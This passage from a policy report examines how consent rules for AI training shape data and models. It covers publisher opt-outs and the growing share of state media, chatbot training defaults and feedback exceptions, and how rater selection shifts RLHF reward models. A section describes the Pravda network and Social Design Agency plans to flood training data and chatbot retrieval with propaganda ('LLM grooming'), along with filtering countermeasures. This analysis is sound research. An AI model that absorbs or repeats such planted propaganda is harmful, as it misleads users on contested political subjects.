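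One publisher can also supply a significant share of the web text in a small language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that state-funded or state-run media supply 6.4% of the Scottish Gaelic pages in FineWeb-2, all from outlets with editorial independence. Much of this presumably comes from the BBC, whose main British site is among those that Fan and colleagues removed. If so, honouring one broadcaster's refusal could remove up to one Gaelic page in sixteen. The English tests in the compliance experiments would not show the effect on a model's Gaelic.

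### Do refusals tilt models towards propaganda?

The tests also did not measure a model's viewpoint. A model could answer as many school science questions correctly as before while giving a different account of a war. The concern is that careful publishers withdraw their text while governments and propagandists, who want readers and charge nothing, leave theirs open.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found refusal rates of 60.0% for reputable news sites and 9.1% for misinformation sites. If misinformation made up 10% of a news collection and every site held the same amount of text, removing all the sites that refuse would raise the misinformation share to about 20%. This is close to a worst case, since a developer may obey only the rules for its own crawler and may keep text it collected earlier.

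Li and colleagues provide the best evidence of what has happened in actual training data. They matched the FineWeb datasets against a database that labels state media outlets as editorially independent or government-controlled, and found 118 million articles from 136 countries. Among state media pages in English, the share from government-controlled outlets was about 40% from 2013 to mid-2016 and about 60% from then until mid-2024, then rose to 93% by mid-2025.

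The two jumps had different causes. In 2016 the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. In 2024 the number from independent outlets fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. Li and colleagues attribute the second jump to publishers opting out. That is an inference from page counts, but the sites that Fan and colleagues removed for opting out include those of the BBC and ABC, Australia's public broadcaster. British and Australian outlets are two of the largest independent sources in the state media collection.

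The 93% figure is easy to misread as a surge of propaganda. State media supplied only 0.36% of all English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying these shares by the controlled and independent percentages gives the following approximate counts:

| English pages per 10,000 | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled state media | 14 | 18 |
| Independent state media | 22 | 1 |

Controlled outlets were probably more common in early 2017, at around 36 pages per 10,000. The main change since 2013 is that independent public broadcasters have almost vanished from the data. Private newspapers, which the study does not cover, could replace some of the missing text, although many also refuse crawlers.

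The "controlled" label also doesn't mean that an outlet's reporting is false. It covers Al Jazeera and, since a 2025 reclassification, Voice of America. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises sharply, from 33% to 82%.

State media supply a far larger share of pages in some other languages, including 17.8% in Uyghur, 7.8% in Belarusian and 7.0% in Serbian in Latin script. Most of these pages come from controlled outlets. Opt-outs are unlikely to be the main reason, because the multilingual data end in mid-2024, before the sharp change in English, and these languages have few other large publishers.

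### From the data to a model's answers

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of how training text affects what models write. One found that models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom. That result is a correlation, but the team also has experimental evidence. According to Li and colleagues, further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable towards the Chinese government. In audits of commercial models, Waight and colleagues found that questions in Chinese produced more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders than the same questions in English.

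These studies show that the balance of sources can affect a model's viewpoint. They do not measure how much opt-outs contribute to this effect, because Chinese media were under state control long before websites began to block AI crawlers. A direct test would be to question pairs of models like those of Fan and colleagues about contested political subjects and compare their answers.

Some propagandists seem to be writing for machines. In February 2024, French government investigators exposed the Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, which then had more than 190 websites. Bergmanis and colleagues cite later investigations which found that it published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently mainly to flood training data, a tactic known as *LLM grooming*. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported on 73 leaked documents from Russia's Social Design Agency, a company under Western sanctions.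 They include plans for Wikipedia-style sites to influence search engines and chatbots, with about 200,000 pages for Germany alone, according to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026). The documents are evidence of intent, but such plans may exaggerate what the agency can achieve.

Even if a crawler had collected all 3.6 million articles, they would make up less than 0.1% of FineWeb-2, a training dataset of about 4.6 billion documents. They could still matter for subjects that hardly anyone else writes about.

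Most of the alarming figures about chatbots and Russian propaganda concern the pages an assistant looks up while answering, so they need to be carefully distinguished from effects on training.

| Study | Assistants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga | Four, during Latvia's 2026 election | Hostile-state sources cited in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English and 4.0% of Latvian |
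| Global Disinformation Index | Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large | Contested or false claims repeated in 70% and 71% of answers on subjects with little mainstream coverage |
| Demos, a British think tank | Five models | About one answer in six supported a sanctioned Russian outlet's claims, and 52% rebutted them |

The first result comes from *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), which examined 18,263 answers and attributes the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI chose subjects that mainstream outlets had not covered, so its rates do not represent ordinary questions. The Demos figures, from about 3,000 answers, appear in InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

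Refusals could also contribute to these results if a reputable publisher blocks the crawler that fetches pages for an assistant. But the publisher could fix that by allowing that crawler while still refusing training. Allowing training would not necessarily give an assistant access to the publisher's latest article.

### Filtering and licensing as a remedy

Developers can respond by removing propaganda and paying for reputable text. Bergmanis and colleagues removed domains on public blacklists and domains under European sanctions, including the Pravda network. Their Russian data still contained a lot of anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so they sorted the documents into 200 topics and deleted those with keywords about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

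Such a filter can delete an independent historian's essay along with a propaganda article, leaving the model with less Russian text on the subjects where a balanced account would be most useful. A blacklist works only on sites that someone has already identified. Bergmanis and colleagues believe they were the first to filter training data for Russian state propaganda in this way, so other developers may not do anything similar. OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT filters harmful content, but that statement is too general to show how much propaganda reaches its training data.

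Licensing can restore text that websites have withheld, as it has for OpenAI with several publishers. But a license helps only the company that signs it, so open projects such as Apertus, which train only on openly available data, do not benefit. If opt-outs do skew models, the effect should therefore be strongest in open models whose developers respect every opt-out and do not filter for propaganda.

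### What if websites had to opt in?

Forecasting the effect of an opt-in rule on the web requires knowing what share of sites expressly allow AI training, and nobody seems to have published a reliable figure. Lawenda, for example, uses categories for several forms of refusal but none for permission.

Two earlier counts give a rough idea of how many sites would give permission. About 1% of Czech Shoptet shops permit all uses. In Calvano's count, only about 4% of sites named GPTBot at all, so fewer than 4% can have allowed it by name. The simulation below extrapolates from these figures. It applies permission rates of 0.1%, 1% and 4% to the 4.9 trillion English tokens in the Apertus table, and assumes that sites which agree hold an average amount of text.

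It also assumes that publishers supplying 0.1% of the text want to influence AI models and all say yes. The formula used earlier for groups of people gives their share of the permitted text.

| Permission rate among other sites | English tokens available | Times a model would have to read them to reach 397 billion | Share from publishers seeking influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 billion | 41 | 50% |
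| 1% | 54 billion | 7 | 9% |
| 4% | 201 billion | 2 | 2% |
| For comparison, the present opt-out rule | 4.5 trillion | Less than 1 | 0.1% |

The 397 billion tokens are the English part of the TildeOpen training data, which is modest by current standards. Bergmanis and colleagues limited repetition to 2.5 times because the risk that a model memorises text rises after training on it three or four times. At a permission rate of 1%, even this model would need far more repetition or much less English.

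The last column may matter more than the lost volume. An opt-in rule selects sites whose owners have a reason to act, and people who publish to influence chatbots have a very good reason, as do companies that want chatbots to recommend their products. Filtering this collection would be much harder than filtering the present web, because unwanted text would make up a larger part of it.

The simulation probably underestimates how much text would be available. Many works already carry an open licence or are in the public domain, and a law could count either as permission, even without a line in robots.txt. An agreement with one very large site could add more text than agreements with thousands of small sites. Site owners also have little reason to state permission today, because silence has the same effect. If hosting companies asked every customer directly, the permission rate could rise far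 above 4%, just as patients agree much more often when asked in person.

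## User conversations and feedback: whose preferences the model learns

Much of a chatbot's knowledge comes from web pages, but how it responds depends largely on later training on conversations and on people's judgements of its answers. That training affects how long its answers are, how readily it disagrees with users and which requests it refuses. If a group is missing from this data, the model may have just as much knowledge but suit that group less well.

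### What chatbots and coding assistants collect by default

In September 2026, most major chatbots still trained on consumer conversations by default, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*. Business customers usually have contracts that keep their data out of training. The table compares four services, using OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, and GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026).

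| Service | Personal accounts | Business accounts | Outside training | Exceptions to a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Training on unless the user opts out | Training off by default | Temporary chats | Conversations with a rated answer; sessions in some security programmes |
| Claude | Training on if the user allows it, with "yes" preset in 2025 | Outside the consumer terms | Deleted chats, for future training | Feedback; chats flagged for safety review |
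| Gemini | Training on while "Keep activity" is on | Separate terms may apply | Temporary chats | Feedback, with up to 24 hours of chats |
| GitHub Copilot | Training on unless the user opts out | No training | Stored contents of private repositories | None listed |

In Google's March 2025 notice, the setting now called "Keep activity" was on by default for adults and off for users under 18.

The feedback exceptions are easy to overlook. Someone who has opted out of ChatGPT training and then presses thumbs-down on one answer may allow the whole conversation to be used for training. At Google, feedback also includes the person's chats from the last 24 hours.

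Opting out may not cover everything a person does with the same company. Turning off ChatGPT's main switch, "Improve the model for everyone", does not change two other settings, one for voice recordings and one for extra context from Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. For people who use ChatGPT without signing in, OpenAI saves the choice in the browser. They would presumably have to opt out again after clearing their browser data, as with the AdChoices cookie.

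Users who opt out can also lose features. Turning off "Keep activity" keeps future chats out of the user's Gemini history and disconnects services such as Google Workspace. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), an interview study, found that ChatGPT's easiest opt-out also switched off chat history, while the form that let users opt out and keep their history was behind a link in a help article. OpenAI has since separated the training and chat history settings.

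Deleting a chat does not always withdraw it. Google's human reviewers read some chats, and Google keeps those for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. The retained copies are disconnected from the user's account.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study led by Jennifer King at Stanford University, compared the policies of six US developers. All six trained on chats by default, according to Stanford's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations*. OpenAI and Microsoft let users opt out, but the researchers found no clear way to do so at Google or Meta.

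### How Anthropic and GitHub changed the default

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer conversations with Claude only if the user had opted in. On 28 August 2025 it announced that it would ask every user of its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train on their conversations. New users chose at sign-up, and existing users saw a pop-up. Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, gave 28 September as the deadline for existing users, but Anthropic's announcement now gives 8 October. Existing users who had not chosen by the deadline had to do so before they could continue using Claude.

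The pop-up required a response, as an active choice would, but "yes" was preselected. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, therefore classes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Cloudflare's question to new customers also came with a preset answer. Active users could not miss Anthropic's question, which removes one cause of the default effect, but the others, such as haste, remain.

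The switch that let Anthropic train on users' data also extended how long it kept that data, from 30 days to five years. A person who didn't mind training but disliked the long storage had to refuse both. The new terms covered only new and resumed chats, so an old conversation stayed out of training unless the user resumed it.

GitHub announced on 25 March 2026 that it would train on data from Copilot, its assistant that suggests code as a developer types. It had not previously used data from any Copilot plan for training, according to Classmethod's *I checked the settings since interaction data from GitHub Copilot Free/Pro/Pro+* (2026). The new rule took effect on 24 April and covers what users of the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans type, the suggestions they accept or edit, the surrounding code, and their ratings. GitHub doesn't train on the stored contents of private repositories, but it may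 use snippets that Copilot processes while someone is working in one.

GitHub users who did not want their data used to train a model had to find a switch under "Privacy" in the settings. They could keep working without answering, and silence counted as consent. GitHub did honour earlier refusals by people who had turned off data collection for product improvement, but those who had allowed it for that purpose had not necessarily agreed to model training.

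If the two companies had the same users, GitHub's design should produce fewer refusals because more people would never see the question. But programmers are probably better than most people at finding and understanding a setting, so GitHub's refusal rate could still be higher.

### How many people opt out

No AI company appears to have published the share of its users who refuse training. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) analysed what they call a representative sample of conversations, but they left out users who had opted out of training. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, which explains its later usage statistics, describes the same exclusion from a sample of 1.8 million conversations and does not give the number of users removed. These samples can represent only people who left training on. If those who opt out use ChatGPT more for work or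 medical questions, the published shares for these uses will be too low.

The nearest thing to a direct measurement comes from *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least monthly. Each respondent saw descriptions of four of nine privacy controls. Of those shown the training opt-out, 14% said they had used one for emotional conversations. About 157 people would have seen that description, so the margin of error is around five percentage points. The respondents had unusually good reasons to opt out, and some who did may have later opted back in.

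The comparison cases from other fields suggest these ranges:

| Design | Users who refuse | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A control that few people find, or one that expires | Under 1% | AdChoices |
| A lasting switch in the settings | 2% to 21% | Quiet Australian health-record trials; Apple's old device-wide switch |
| A question that everyone must answer, with "yes" preset | 16% to 64% | Cookie notices with ticked boxes; Apple's prompt, which has no preset |

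ChatGPT and Copilot belong in the second row and Anthropic's pop-up in the third. All three ranges are extrapolations. The upper end of the third range is probably too high for Claude, because users had to change a preset answer to refuse Anthropic's pop-up but not to refuse Apple's prompt.

DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026) found that in June 2026, 53% of respondents did not know, or were not sure, that companies use chatbot conversations for training. Many people therefore do not know there is anything to refuse. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and has an interest in the subject, but the figure is consistent with the low rates of refusal.

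Telling people about the training opt-out may put some of them off the product. In Kwesi and colleagues' survey, the opt-out made people feel less protected than any other control did. Many had not realised that a company might train on their conversations until they read about the opt-out. An even smaller study suggests that explanations can also make people more willing to share. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), researchers put the opt-out in plain view. Four students opted out and five kept sharing, including one who had meant to opt out until they read OpenAI's description of the setting.

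### Who is left after each stage

Opting out is one of several reasons a person's preferences may not reach the model. Another is not using the model. About half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Heavy users also count for more than light ones. By July 2025, people aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of adults' ChatGPT messages, Harvard University (2025) reported. Roughly 80% of weekly users had typically male names in early 2023, but Chatterji and colleagues found that the gap between the sexes had shrunk dramatically by mid-2025.

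Contracts also keep many people's work conversations out of the training data. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* warns that its statistics, which cover only individual accounts, probably underrepresent business and technical uses. The same must be true of any training set that leaves out business accounts. GitHub excludes programmers on company plans, and heise online's *Only with opt-out* (2026) reports that students and teachers with free Pro accounts are exempt too. Copilot could therefore learn more from hobby projects and freelance work than from the large shared codebases of its corporate customers. GitHub has partly filled this gap by training first on data from employees of its parent company, Microsoft. It reports that users then accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages.

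Little is known about the people who refuse to let their conversations be used for training, but a person can object to training without refusing it. About one in six of Kwesi and colleagues' participants believed that no privacy control offered real protection. People who believe this may leave training on because they see no point in turning it off.

Others take part but hold back some conversations. Of the participants shown a delete button, 46% said they had used one to remove emotionally sensitive chats, more than three times the share who had used a training opt-out. A company could report 95% participation and still have little data on how people in distress want a chatbot to respond. This is an inference, because the survey did not measure how many chats each person had deleted or whether a company had already trained on them.

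The last stage removes far more than the others. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined a chat tool for software developers in which users could rate each answer with a thumb up or down. They did so on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. If chatbots in general are similar, 98% of conversations have no rating, so missing ratings exclude far more of them than a 10% opt-out rate would. For training that relies on these ratings, who rates answers probably matters much more than who opts out.

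*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users. Daily users were more likely to have given thumbs ratings, and people who had worked with AI tools before were more likely to have written comments. Both associations were weak. The sample was mostly young and male, and the researchers had looked for people who gave feedback, so the survey cannot be used to estimate what share of all users give it. Among the 78 respondents who had not used the main feedback features, the most common reason was not knowing about them.

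The way feedback is collected also affects how positive it is. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), 76% of Claude users' ratings from October 2024 were positive, as were 73% from November. Feedback in the text of conversations tends to be negative. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that people often complained in their later messages and seldom praised an answer. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of messages, since satisfied users often leave without commenting. The studies cover different services, but a company that read only its button ratings would probably think its users were happier than a company that read their replies.

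Developers have a reason to train on users' ordinary replies, which far outnumber ratings. The method in *Reading Between the Lines*, which infers satisfaction from a user's next message, could draw on about 83% of turns. As training shifts from ratings to replies, the model also learns from people who never rate anything, and an opt-out removes relatively more data.

### From a rating to a reward model

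The usual way to train a model on preferences is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. It runs as follows:

1. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. They may be paid raters or ordinary users, to whom ChatGPT sometimes shows a pair of answers.
2. The company trains a *reward model*, a second model that predicts these choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and in the standard version the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>). Equal scores mean an even chance. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the recorded choices.
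3. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. A penalty keeps the chatbot from moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

The reward model also scores answers that no person has seen, so the raters' preferences affect the answers every user gets, including users who have never rated anything.

Cooper and Zafiroglu describe how OpenAI combined ChatGPT users' reports of false answers with other labelled comparisons to train reward models, which made GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to invent facts. They do not separate the effect of the users' reports from that of the other data.

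A group's share of the ratings matters, as an invented example shows. People ask a chatbot to comment on their writing, and it can reply bluntly or gently. One fifth of users prefer the blunt reply 80% of the time, and everyone else prefers it 45% of the time. If all users rate equally often, the blunt reply wins 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 45% = 52% of comparisons. The reward model then scores the blunt reply ln(0.52 ÷ 0.48) = 0.08 higher than the gentle one.

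If the first group rates only a fifth as often as the rest, the formula for a group's share of a dataset gives it about 5% of the ratings instead of 20%. The blunt reply then wins 47% of comparisons, and the reward model switches to favouring the gentle reply, scoring it 0.13 higher, even though no user's preferences have changed.

The next step of training can enlarge this small difference. In the standard method, training multiplies the odds of a blunt reply by *e*<sup>gap ÷ *β*</sup>, where the gap is the difference in scores and *β* is the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot starts out giving each reply half the time, the results are:

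| Share of ratings from the first group | Comparisons won by the blunt reply | Blunt replies if *β* = 1 | Blunt replies if *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52% | 52% | 69% |
| 5% | 47% | 47% | 21% |

With a weak penalty, a five-point shift in the ratings produces a 48-point shift in behaviour. The winning reply changes only because the other users are almost evenly divided. If they preferred the blunt reply 30% of the time, the gentle reply would win under either share. A missing group therefore has the most effect on questions where the other users are closely divided.

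The calculation also assumes that the reward model cannot distinguish between the two groups. If the first group writes in its own language, the model can learn separate scores for that language, and other people's ratings will not outweigh the group's. But those scores would be based on few ratings and could be unreliable.

### Volunteers and recruited raters

Outsiders cannot inspect the companies' own data, so most research relies on conversations that people have agreed to share. The best-known collection, WildChat, offered free access to OpenAI's models to anyone who let researchers publish the chats. Nobody knows who these volunteers were, but *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that they may have had low incomes, lived in countries where ChatGPT is banned, or wanted to test the models with prohibited requests. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found large spikes of identical templates for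 jobs such as translation in the later data, apparently from automated use of the free access, and left out everything from September 2024 onwards.

For PRISM, released in 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 participants from 75 countries, including samples meant to represent the British and American populations. They recorded who the participants were and how they rated answers from 21 models. The ranking of the models varied with who took part and what they talked about. This is direct evidence that the choice of raters affects which answers get the highest ratings, though the team did not train a new chatbot on each group's ratings.

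A newer dataset records ordinary use by known participants. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers paid 300 people recruited through Prolific to request their own ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and share them. The dataset contains 138,000 conversations, about 460 per person, along with the ratings people gave at the time and a survey of their backgrounds. Researchers could use it to check which users rate answers. But everyone in it was willing to share years of private chats with researchers for money, so people who value privacy highly must be scarce.

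Preference training may change whose views a model expresses. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers with American opinion polls. Models trained on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, well-educated and well-paid Americans than models without such training did. The two kinds of model also differed in ways other than their raters, so the comparison can't show that the raters' backgrounds caused the change.

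### Do people who opt out lose influence?

One argument for leaving the training setting on is that a model learns from the people who take part, so those who refuse give up their influence on how it behaves. If cautious people refuse most often, chatbots may come to suit less cautious users better.

A single person gives up almost no influence by refusing, because one user among hundreds of millions barely affects a reward model. People with similar preferences lose influence when many of them refuse, but even then the loss may be modest. If 10% of users refuse and they differ from the rest by 20 percentage points on some preference, the average among the remaining users is two points off the average for all users. A difference of that size matters only where opinion is almost evenly split or where later training magnifies it.

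OpenAI and Google may still train on conversations in which a person chooses to give feedback, even if that person has opted out of training. Someone could therefore opt out and rate only the answers they care about, though this would also share the conversations containing those answers. If few people rate answers, this person could have more influence on the model than someone who allows training but never gives feedback.

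Developers can reply that they don't need everyone's conversations, because they can recruit a balanced panel of raters and weight each group properly. PRISM shows that recruiting such a panel is practical. A panel also addresses the earlier stages of selection, since it can include people who never use chatbots and people whose employers' contracts keep their work out of training.

Balancing a panel by age, sex and country does not balance it by attitude to privacy, and people who refuse to share their chats may also decline to join. Panel members also judge answers to questions they may not have themselves. Someone paid to compare two replies about a bereavement may choose differently from someone who has just suffered one. A panel can also cover a narrower range of subjects than users' conversations do, even if its members are better balanced. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*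 found that the user conversations in its training data were more diverse than two standard datasets of annotated preferences.

A developer could test how much opt-outs skew the preferences a model learns without using anyone's private chats. It could ask members of a paid panel whether they have turned off training in the chatbots they use, then compare which answers the two groups prefer. If they prefer the same answers, opt-outs have little effect on the model. Otherwise, the developer can give more weight to the panel members who opted out, although it would still be using them as a proxy for people who would never join a panel.

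Cooper and Zafiroglu doubt that either ratings or panels give people much of a say. Among their respondents who had written comments to OpenAI, most wanted to improve the product's performance, and concern about social or ethical effects was the least common of the listed motives. They argue that the rating buttons encourage this focus on performance, since a user can judge an answer but can't discuss it with other users or question what the system is for. On this view, a person who leaves training on gains some influence over the chatbot's style but almost none over the company's decisions.

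## Choosing a default and checking its effect

A consent rule determines whether data is used for training when people don't state a choice. Developers set this default for their users, hosting platforms for their customers' sites, and regulators for everyone. They have to weigh the volume and balance of the data, how much effort the rule requires of people, and how far the outcome reflects decisions people actually made.

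### Four designs compared

Besides the opt-out rule, the opt-in rule and active choice, the table includes a fourth design, in which a platform sets refusal as the default for its customers and tells them it has done so.

| Design | Volume | Representativeness | Who has to make an effort | What the outcome reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out rule | Highest, often over 80% of people | Usually good if few people in any group refuse | People who object | A refusal is a decision, but participation may be silence |
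| Opt-in rule | From under 1% on a hidden page to over 80% in a clinic | Tends to lose people who never act | People who are willing | Participation is a decision, but absence may be silence |
| Active choice | Close to the willing share of those who see the question | Loses people who object or never reach the question | Everyone, briefly | Both answers are decisions, if people read the question |
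| Refusal preset by a platform, with disclosure | Low on that platform's sites | Can remove most sites of one type, such as shops | Owners who want to contribute | Permission is a decision, but a refusal may be the platform's |

Users who never make a decision are included under an opt-out rule and left out under an opt-in rule, and neither outcome shows what they want. Suppose a tenth of users make a decision on a settings page, and half of those want to take part. Under the opt-out rule, 95% of users take part, but only one in 19 of them chose to. Under the opt-in rule, the 5% who take part all chose to, but only one in 19 of the people left out chose to stay out.

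Active choice avoids this problem, but someone has to ask people to choose. An AI company can ask its users when they log in, but it cannot use a crawler to ask website owners. A regulator who wanted active choice on the web would therefore have to require hosting companies to ask them, and would still need a rule for owners who never answer.

Where people will stay silent, the better default depends on what they would have said. Let *q* be the share of silent people who would agree if someone asked them, and let *k* be how many times worse it is to include an unwilling person than to leave out a willing one. The opt-out rule wrongs fewer people, weighted by *k*, if

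*q* > *k* ÷ (1 + *k*).

*q* has to exceed 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and 80% if wrongful inclusion is four times as bad as the other error.

About 83% of the South Australian mothers who made their own decision were willing to share their children's vaccination records. If the mothers who didn't respond felt the same, the opt-out rule was the better choice unless wrongful inclusion was nearly five times as bad as wrongful exclusion. For app tracking, 36% of the people asked agreed, so an opt-out rule is better only if wrongful inclusion is little more than half as bad as wrongful exclusion, a judgment few people would accept. The formula leaves out benefits to others, such as safer vaccines, which can justify an opt-out rule at a lower *q*.

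### The case for opt-in

Hundreds of millions of items in CommonPool, a public collection of images and captions, carry a copyright or do-not-scrape notice. Hutiri and colleagues, who work at Sony AI, cite this as evidence that developers ignore refusals. They also argue that an opt-out rule would fail even if every developer obeyed it.

The first objection to opt-out rules is that copyright requires permission by default, and treating silence as consent reverses that. The second is that owners cannot opt out every copy of their work. A photographer can edit the robots.txt file on their own site, but not the files of the agencies, blogs and social networks that show the same picture. Owners also cannot keep up with every AI developer, especially artists who work alone. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who founded Fairly Trained, which certifies models trained on licensed data, raised similar objections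 in 2024.

The third reason is that training is hard to undo. Once a model has learned from a work, later models can train on the first model's output, and by then nobody can trace whose work made that output possible.

Defenders of opt-out can answer that silence is not refusal either, and that an opt-in collection would over-represent publishers with something to promote. A narrower remedy for the problem of copies could be a register that identifies works instead of websites, so that an owner could refuse once for all copies of a work. A collective body could handle refusals for artists who lack the time.

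The irreversibility objection is harder to answer, but it also applies to careless opt-ins. Hutiri and colleagues concede that agreeing to training takes "a disproportionate amount of trust" in developers, because the owner cannot control what happens to the model afterwards. A waiting period between notice and training would help under either rule.

### The case for opt-out

The main argument for an opt-out rule is that it keeps more of the available data. Most people and site owners will never state a choice, and many of them would not mind their data being used. An opt-in rule excludes their data along with the objectors' data. This loss matters most for small languages and rare subjects, which have the least data to begin with.

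A second argument concerns competition. Longpre and colleagues warn that restrictions hurt small companies and research projects most, because they cannot afford licences. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, cautions in its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* that a rash court decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy. Multinationals would then sell AI as a service, and the questions of creators' consent and how to divide revenue would remain unsolved.

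Opponents reply that the opt-out rule does not give small developers equal access either, because large publishers already refuse crawlers and then license their text to companies that can pay. In the European Union, universities and other non-profit research organisations have their own exception, so their research does not depend on the rule for companies. Small commercial developers therefore have the most to lose, and lawmakers could help them more directly, for instance by paying for openly licensed collections.

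Coverage is the stronger argument, but it depends on a guess about what silent people want. A pilot with an active choice can test that guess by measuring willingness directly. A developer that relies on coverage without running such a pilot is asking others to take *q* on trust.

### Consent each time a work is used

Hutiri and colleagues think both rules are too crude, because a musician may be happy with one use of a song and appalled by another. They propose checking consent when someone asks a model to produce something:

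1. A program reads the user's request and picks out any named work, artist or voice.
2. A second program looks up each name in a registry, where owners list the uses they allow.
3. The model produces the result only if the request meets every owner's conditions.
4. The system records the use, so that the owner can receive payment.

Anything missing from the registry is off limits, which makes this an opt-in rule. Owners can change or withdraw permission, or grant it for a limited time. In the paper's example, a user asks for "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the musician Grimes. The system declines because Grimes allows her voice to be used only with a user's own material, and the song's owners have not registered it.

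Low participation in the registry would do less damage than low participation under an opt-in rule for training. Users could not request an unlisted singer by name, but the model would lose no training data. The registry does not settle whether a developer may train on the singer's recordings, and Hutiri and colleagues treat consent to training as a separate step.

They also name several weaknesses. A request for "anime" refers to no particular owner, so there is nobody to ask. Famous artists would probably earn most of the money, and the registry would need the industry's support and someone trusted to run it. Some creators reject AI in their field on any terms. Sony also owns one of the largest music companies, which would benefit from payment for each use.

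### What counts as a valid refusal in Europe

Courts have disagreed about which refusals of commercial text and data mining are valid under the EU's copyright directive, which gives "machine-readable means" as an example of how to refuse. The summaries of rulings below draw on Lawenda and on Paul Keller's *LAION Round 2* (Open Future, 2025).

| Court | Form of refusal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam District Court, October 2024 | A robots.txt file naming only certain AI crawlers | Insufficient |
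| Budapest Court of Appeal, December 2024 | A robots.txt file | Machine-readable |
| Danish Maritime and Commercial Court, October 2025 | A ban on a web page setting out the site's data policy | Can be sufficient |
| Higher Regional Court of Hamburg, December 2025 | A plain-language ban in a photo agency's terms, as of 2021 | Insufficient |

Only the Hamburg case concerned data for AI. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit association that built a public dataset of 5.85 billion links between images and text. The judges held that software must be able to interpret a refusal and automatically leave out the content. They judged this by the technology of 2021, before language models that can read ordinary prose were widely available. Keller doubts that a court would decide the same way on facts from 2025.

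The ruling has two other limits. It covers building a dataset, not training a model on it, as Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* points out. LAION also won under the research exception, which no refusal can override, according to heise online's *AI Training*.

Kneschke appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which heard the case on 3 September 2026. Shortly afterwards, Preiss (2026) reported in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that the judges were poised to refer it to the EU's Court of Justice. A referral would delay the final ruling. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date of the German court's decision.

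The EU court already has one such case, between the Hungarian publisher Like Company and Google. Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges as an advocate general, published his views on 3 November in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026). He considers the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing shows that Google trained on the publisher's articles, and he calls some of his remarks on them provisional. He thinks the mining exception usually covers training if the developer has lawful access and the owner has not refused. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports that he accepts robots.txt as a refusal, and even website terms if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. The judges often follow such opinions but do not have to, and they have set no date for their ruling.

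It is still unclear whether a vendor default counts as the owner's refusal. The Hamburg judges attributed the photo agency's ban to the photographer and treated the agency as a licensee acting within a contract. A shop platform also has a contract with its customers, but it may hold no licence to their texts. It could strengthen its position by stating in the contract that it reserves rights for them and by telling them how to change the setting. If the courts reject vendor defaults, most of the refusals on the Czech and Slovak lists could lose their legal force.

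The European Commission is reviewing the copyright rules. In January 2026 it closed a consultation on which technical methods of opting out AI companies must recognise, but by October it had not published a list.

### A shared signal for refusing training

Developers have moved faster than the Commission. On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said they would recognise a single group of lines in robots.txt as a refusal of AI training, as Sasson (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*. The proposal comes from an employee of Anthropic, which also supports it. This version refuses training on a whole site except its press kit:

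```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
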